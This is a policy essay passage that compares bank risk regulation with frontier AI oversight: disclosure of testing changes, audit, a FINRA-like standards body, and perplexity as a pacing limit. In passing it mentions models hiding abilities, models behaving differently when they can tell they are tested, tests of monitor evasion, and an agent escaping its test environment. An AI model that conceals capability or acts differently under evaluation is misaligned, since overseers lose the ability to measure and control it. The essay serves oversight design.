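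Matching the thresholds carries over any mistake in the old one. If the old test used textbook questions and the new one measures practical laboratory skill, the new test may need its own threshold. But the developer should have to give evidence for the change, and use the matched threshold until it has some. It also has to introduce the new test before every recent model scores above 95% on the old one. After that, only weak models' scores will show how the two tests relate, and the developer has to guess the relationship for stronger ones.

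### Disclosing a change of method

After the JPMorgan losses, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations wanted banks to disclose any new model that substantially lowered their measured risk. A similar rule for AI would have to cover how developers run their tests as well as which tests they use. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task on 10% of attempts. If the tester gives it ten independent attempts and counts the task as completed when at least one succeeds, the model's completion rate is 65%. A developer that switches from ten attempts to one can therefore lower the rate it reports from 65% to 10% without changing the model or the test.

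California's 30-day disclosure rule might not cover a change in how a developer assesses risk, because the rule applies only to the safety framework. A better rule would require the developer to publish results under both the old and new methods before the launch.

Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret. The questions in a test for biological weapons could help someone make such a weapon, and it is easy to train a model to pass a published test. Developers can still disclose that they changed the number of attempts and what difference it made. Reporting every change would be impractical, because developers adjust their tests all the time and a regulator would soon stop reading the reports. A rule could instead require disclosure only when the changes since the last published assessment have together lowered the measured danger by more than a set amount. Counting the changes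 together would stop a developer from avoiding the rule by splitting a large reduction into small steps.

### Internal audit

Internal auditors are employees who check a company's controls and report directly to its board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that anyone was checking AI developers' controls across the whole company. Outside assessors mostly tested particular models or certified computer security. Gomez and colleagues divided the possible work into three levels:

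| Level | What auditors would check | How quickly their findings go out of date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Whether tests for dangerous abilities and filters on its output work | Fast | High |
| The systems around it | Access to unreleased models, logging, monitoring, response to incidents | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Who can approve a launch, who can stop one, how warnings reach the board | Slowest | Low |

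The middle level looks especially useful. The missing filters on Anthropic's contractor traffic were a fault of this kind. An auditor with ordinary skills and very little knowledge of AI could have found it by listing every route into the model and checking that the filters were running on each one.

Gomez and colleagues favoured a mixed team, in which a chief auditor employed by the company brings in outside specialists and decides how much each can see. Major models came out about every 110 days, so a company that audited its tests once a year would release three models between audits. To address this, they suggested checking different controls at different intervals.

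In a 2024 analysis, Jonas Schuett favoured internal audit but doubted that auditors could stay independent in a fast-moving company run by its founders. Even an accurate audit achieves little if the people who receive it don't act on it. JPMorgan's internal auditors had described the Chief Investment Office's credit trades as proprietary strategies, but the bank went on calling them hedges.

AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) recommends borrowing another practice from finance, in which each type of risk has one named owner and the owners meet regularly as a committee. This would help when nobody knows who is responsible for a risk. But the CIO had its own senior risk manager, who pressed for the new VaR model and dismissed the higher estimate that followed.

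### Capital held against model risk

A more ambitious proposal would make developers hold capital in proportion to the risk of their models. Its supporters argue that investors would then see the cost of poor safety in a company's accounts and press it to do better. Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion must hold 20% of that amount as capital if nobody can verify its model's safety, but only 5% if the model passes a set of tests. Passing would free $7.5 billion. If capital costs six percentage points a year more than debt, the company would save $450 million a year, which would pay for a lot of safety research.

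However, the company would also save the $450 million by persuading someone to make the tests easier. AI developers don't currently have a capital charge that falls when they report less risk. This proposal would give them one, and with it the incentive to understate risk that banking regulators have spent thirty years trying to contain.

Capital would also be less useful in AI than in banking. A bank's capital absorbs the bank's own losses, but most of the harm from a biological attack or a runaway AI system would fall on people with no connection to the developer. The developer's capital would help them only if a court or a law made the company pay. Even then, $10 billion would cover 1% of a $1 trillion disaster. Holding capital makes more sense for smaller and more frequent harms, such as damage by AI agents that break into other companies' systems. Insurers could learn to price those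 harms from experience.

### Early warning across the industry

Bank regulators learned in 2008 that checking each bank separately can miss a danger that builds up at all of them. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) applies this lesson to the AI systems that developers use internally, including for their own research. Under the first part of its proposal, developers would report dangerous abilities, signs of autonomy and security breaches to a government clearing house, which would pass the reports to groups able to prepare defences.

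The second part would tie safeguards to three measures: effective compute-at-risk, cumulative red-team hours (time spent attacking a system to find its faults) and an alignment robustness score. If abilities grew faster, developers would automatically have to strengthen their safeguards, much as banks must hold more capital when their risk-weighted assets rise. An index would also track how quickly abilities were growing across the leading developers.

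The model for this index is the countercyclical capital buffer, an extra requirement that regulators can impose on banks during a lending boom. Regulators use the credit-to-GDP gap as a guide, which measures how far lending, relative to the size of the economy, has risen above its long-run trend. They don't have to act when the gap is high, but they do have to address it publicly. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* recommends the same "guided discretion" for AI because companies find ways around fixed thresholds.

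Economists could test the credit gap against many past banking crises, but there have been no AI catastrophes against which to test an index of AI progress. An alignment score would also depend on debatable choices of method, and developers would have a strong incentive to argue for the choices that improved it, as the CIO's traders did when they tried to "win on the methodology". The reporting scheme avoids both problems because a company can report an escaped agent or a stolen model without estimating anything.

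### Supervised self-regulation

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for an American standards body for frontier AI. Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* explains that Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees securities brokers rather than banks. Brokers fund FINRA, which writes and enforces rules for them under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop.

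*US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that under Hassabis's plan, independent technical experts would review AI models and the industry would pay for the staff and computing power. The body would work with government agencies and national laboratories on tests for cyberattacks and biological threats. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the idea. Developers had reason to want settled rules. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 model by imposing export controls, and the White House had put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations.

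The main argument for such a body is that it could bind all the leading developers at once. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* attributes weak safety to competition, because a company that delays a launch to do more testing loses customers and investors. A common rule on testing would remove much of this disadvantage. Industry funding would also let the body pay market wages, which a government agency can't easily do. In this version, each developer would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors whom the supervising agency approved.

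Those board seats are the plan's weak point. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, so no single broker has much influence over it. A frontier AI body might have only five or six members, so two or three that opposed a strict test could make up a large part of the board. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* replies that AI companies already lobby heavily in private, and that a formal process would at least be public. That is a fair point, but a company that votes on its own rules has more power than one that only lobbies.

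WLF (2026), a legal group that favours free enterprise, describes the FINRA model as an attempt at a middle way between free markets and direct control. The model also raises a constitutional problem, because American courts limit how much government power a private body can use without official review. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, describes a version that would reduce this problem. Accredited evaluators would test models and audit developers, but a federal agency would make the final decision on anything that could block a launch.

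Others would give the work to government supervisors directly. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that supervision might be the best way to manage the risks while leaving room for innovation. Wills defines supervision as giving officials the power to demand information and wide discretion over how to use it. This suits a field where detailed rules go out of date within months. Its success also depends on what officials choose to examine, as the JPMorgan case shows. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* warns that supervisors can be captured by the companies they watch.

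### Perplexity as a common yardstick

Bank regulators can compare a bank's own risk figure with the result of a standard formula used for every bank, but AI has no such formula. OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a starting point in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026), publishing OpenAI's record on a measure called perplexity and asking other developers to use the same measure.

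Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen. The model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, while one that gives each a probability of one in five has a lower, better perplexity of 5. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for good results.

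Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, endorsed the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ" and wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

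#### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. First, loss does not reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Second, a developer can alter the figure by changing how it trains the model or formats the evaluation, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Third, a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

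OpenAI's own models illustrate the first problem. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports how Kaplan compared their loss with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

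A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concluded that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound", and expects developers to shift their effort to whatever the limit doesn't cover, much as banks did with 364-day credit lines under the 1988 rules.

A developer needs a good model to get a good perplexity on hidden text, but can easily get a bad one on purpose, and a limit on perplexity would give it a reason to do so. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, though it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick at once, but might miss a subtler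 one. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and train the model a little further to bring out any ability the company has hidden.

Even honest figures from different companies are hard to compare, because each company divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0, and their perplexities are 2.2 and 2.7. Measuring the loss per character on the same hidden text would solve this problem. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could assemble such a text fairly easily. The Basel Committee did something similar when it gave banks identical portfolios to measure.

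#### How much a limit could achieve

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much AI progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this held for the leading developers, a limit could at most halve the pace of progress. It may not hold, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

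Larsen and colleagues also worried that during a pause in pretraining, developers would keep discovering better methods without using them, and could then advance very quickly once the limit was lifted or someone broke it. They still supported the proposal, provided a reasonable outside body judged compliance, because it would give people more time and could be improved later.

According to Faisal, Kaplan would use three measures instead of one: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors working inside each company would verify them. The proposal covers more of what matters, but each part involves more judgement than perplexity does, and Anthropic itself calculates the capability score in the table.

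Perplexity looks more useful as a check than as a limit. Like the output floor for banks, it would give supervisors a second figure to compare with the one a company produces by its own methods. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) argues that the most important comparison at first is between models from the same company, which doesn't require a common scale. If perplexity fell sharply from one model to the next while the developer's tests for dangerous abilities showed no change, a supervisor would have reason to ask why. Developers would have less to gain from distorting perplexity if it only prompted questions than if it set a limit. The check would still miss progress like that from GPT-4o to o3, so supervisors would also need a capability score.

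### Checking a claim about a rare event

A bank makes a new VaR prediction every trading day and can check about 250 of them a year. The claim that an AI system has less than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year gets one check a year. If the true chance is 1% and the years are independent, the probability of n years without a catastrophe is 0.99ⁿ. To support the claim at 95% confidence, this has to fall to 5%:

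n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298

So it would take about 300 years without a catastrophe. Combining several developers' records would shorten the wait only if their systems were equally dangerous and independent of one another. No AI model stays in use for even a small part of that time, so the record would also mix very different systems.

A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose one expert puts the yearly risk of a catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 10%. The chance of five years without one is 95% if the first expert is right and 59% if the second is. Someone who initially thought both equally likely to be right would, after five such years, give the first expert a 62% chance. A developer that estimated its yearly risk at 1% when it was actually 10% would probably still have a clean record after five years, and could cite that record as proof of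 its caution.

Banks have this problem too, with risk measures other than daily VaR. The comprehensive risk measure estimated a one-in-a-thousand-year loss, and testing it at the same confidence would take about 3,000 years. The Basel Committee replaced it with a formula. AI regulators can't do this yet because nobody knows what the formula should be, but they can be similarly cautious and refuse to decide whether a developer may launch a model based on a precise-looking probability of catastrophe alone.

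Developers can still test parts of their case. By the same calculation, 300 independent attacks on a filter without a success support the claim that fewer than 1% of such attacks succeed, and a team can make 300 attacks in days. But AI Frontiers notes that AI risk, unlike many other risks, often involves an adversary. Someone who can make 100 independent attempts against a filter that fails 1% of the time has a 63% chance of getting through, and will look for attacks that the testers never tried. Unlike a bond, an AI model may also behave differently if it can tell that someone is testing it.

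### Release dates and rivals

A bank gains a little from every dollar by which it lowers its measured risk, whereas an AI developer gains only if a lower score crosses a threshold, and then it may gain a great deal. In this respect, the developer is more like the CIO in the week it was over its VaR limit than a bank calculating its capital. If a developer expects a new model to bring in $500 million a month, a six-week delay costs it about $700 million. By comparison, the CIO's planned model changes would have saved JPMorgan perhaps $34 million a year. The pressure to lower the score is also strongest in the last days before a launch, when validators have the least time.

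AI developers are not always biased towards understating danger. A developer may want investors and customers to know how capable its models are, whereas banks do not advertise a high VaR. Developers have also accepted costly delays. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from its test environment, and Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks in November. These decisions were voluntary, and a company under more pressure from its rivals might decide differently. But they show that a supervisor can't assume it knows which way a developer's figures are wrong, as it can with a weakly capitalised bank.

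### Access, skill and a duty to ask

Outside assessors of AI often lack access to the evidence, and most people with the skill to judge it work for the developers. More access and higher pay would help with these problems, but AI supervisors could still make the mistake that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency made at JPMorgan. It had both access and skill, yet asked nothing about the 2012 model change.

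Side-by-side testing and disclosure are the banking practices that best suit AI despite the differences between the two fields, because they can force someone to question a change in method. Neither requires anyone to know the true probability of a catastrophe. If a developer changes its tests in a way that lowers the measured danger by, say, a third, a rule could require it to give a supervisor the results under both methods and wait two weeks for questions before the launch. With a major model every 110 days, this would be a modest delay, and most of the changes would turn out to be reasonable. The rule would work whether the developer had made an honest mistake or wanted a lower figure, and it could also cover changes that raise the measured danger.

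Outside validation and internal audit apply to AI developers in a more limited way. They can establish whether a developer ran the tests it described and whether its safeguards were switched on, but they can't confirm that the remaining risk is small. Capital requirements apply least well, because they depend on a measurement of risk that nobody can yet make and would give developers a financial incentive to understate that risk.

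Requiring developers to compare a new test with the old one cannot reveal a danger that neither covers. Before 2008, banks' trading models largely left out the risk that borrowers would default, so comparing two versions of such a model would not have exposed the gap. The best protection is for outsiders to design some of the tests and for developers to report accidents and near misses that their assessments did not predict.
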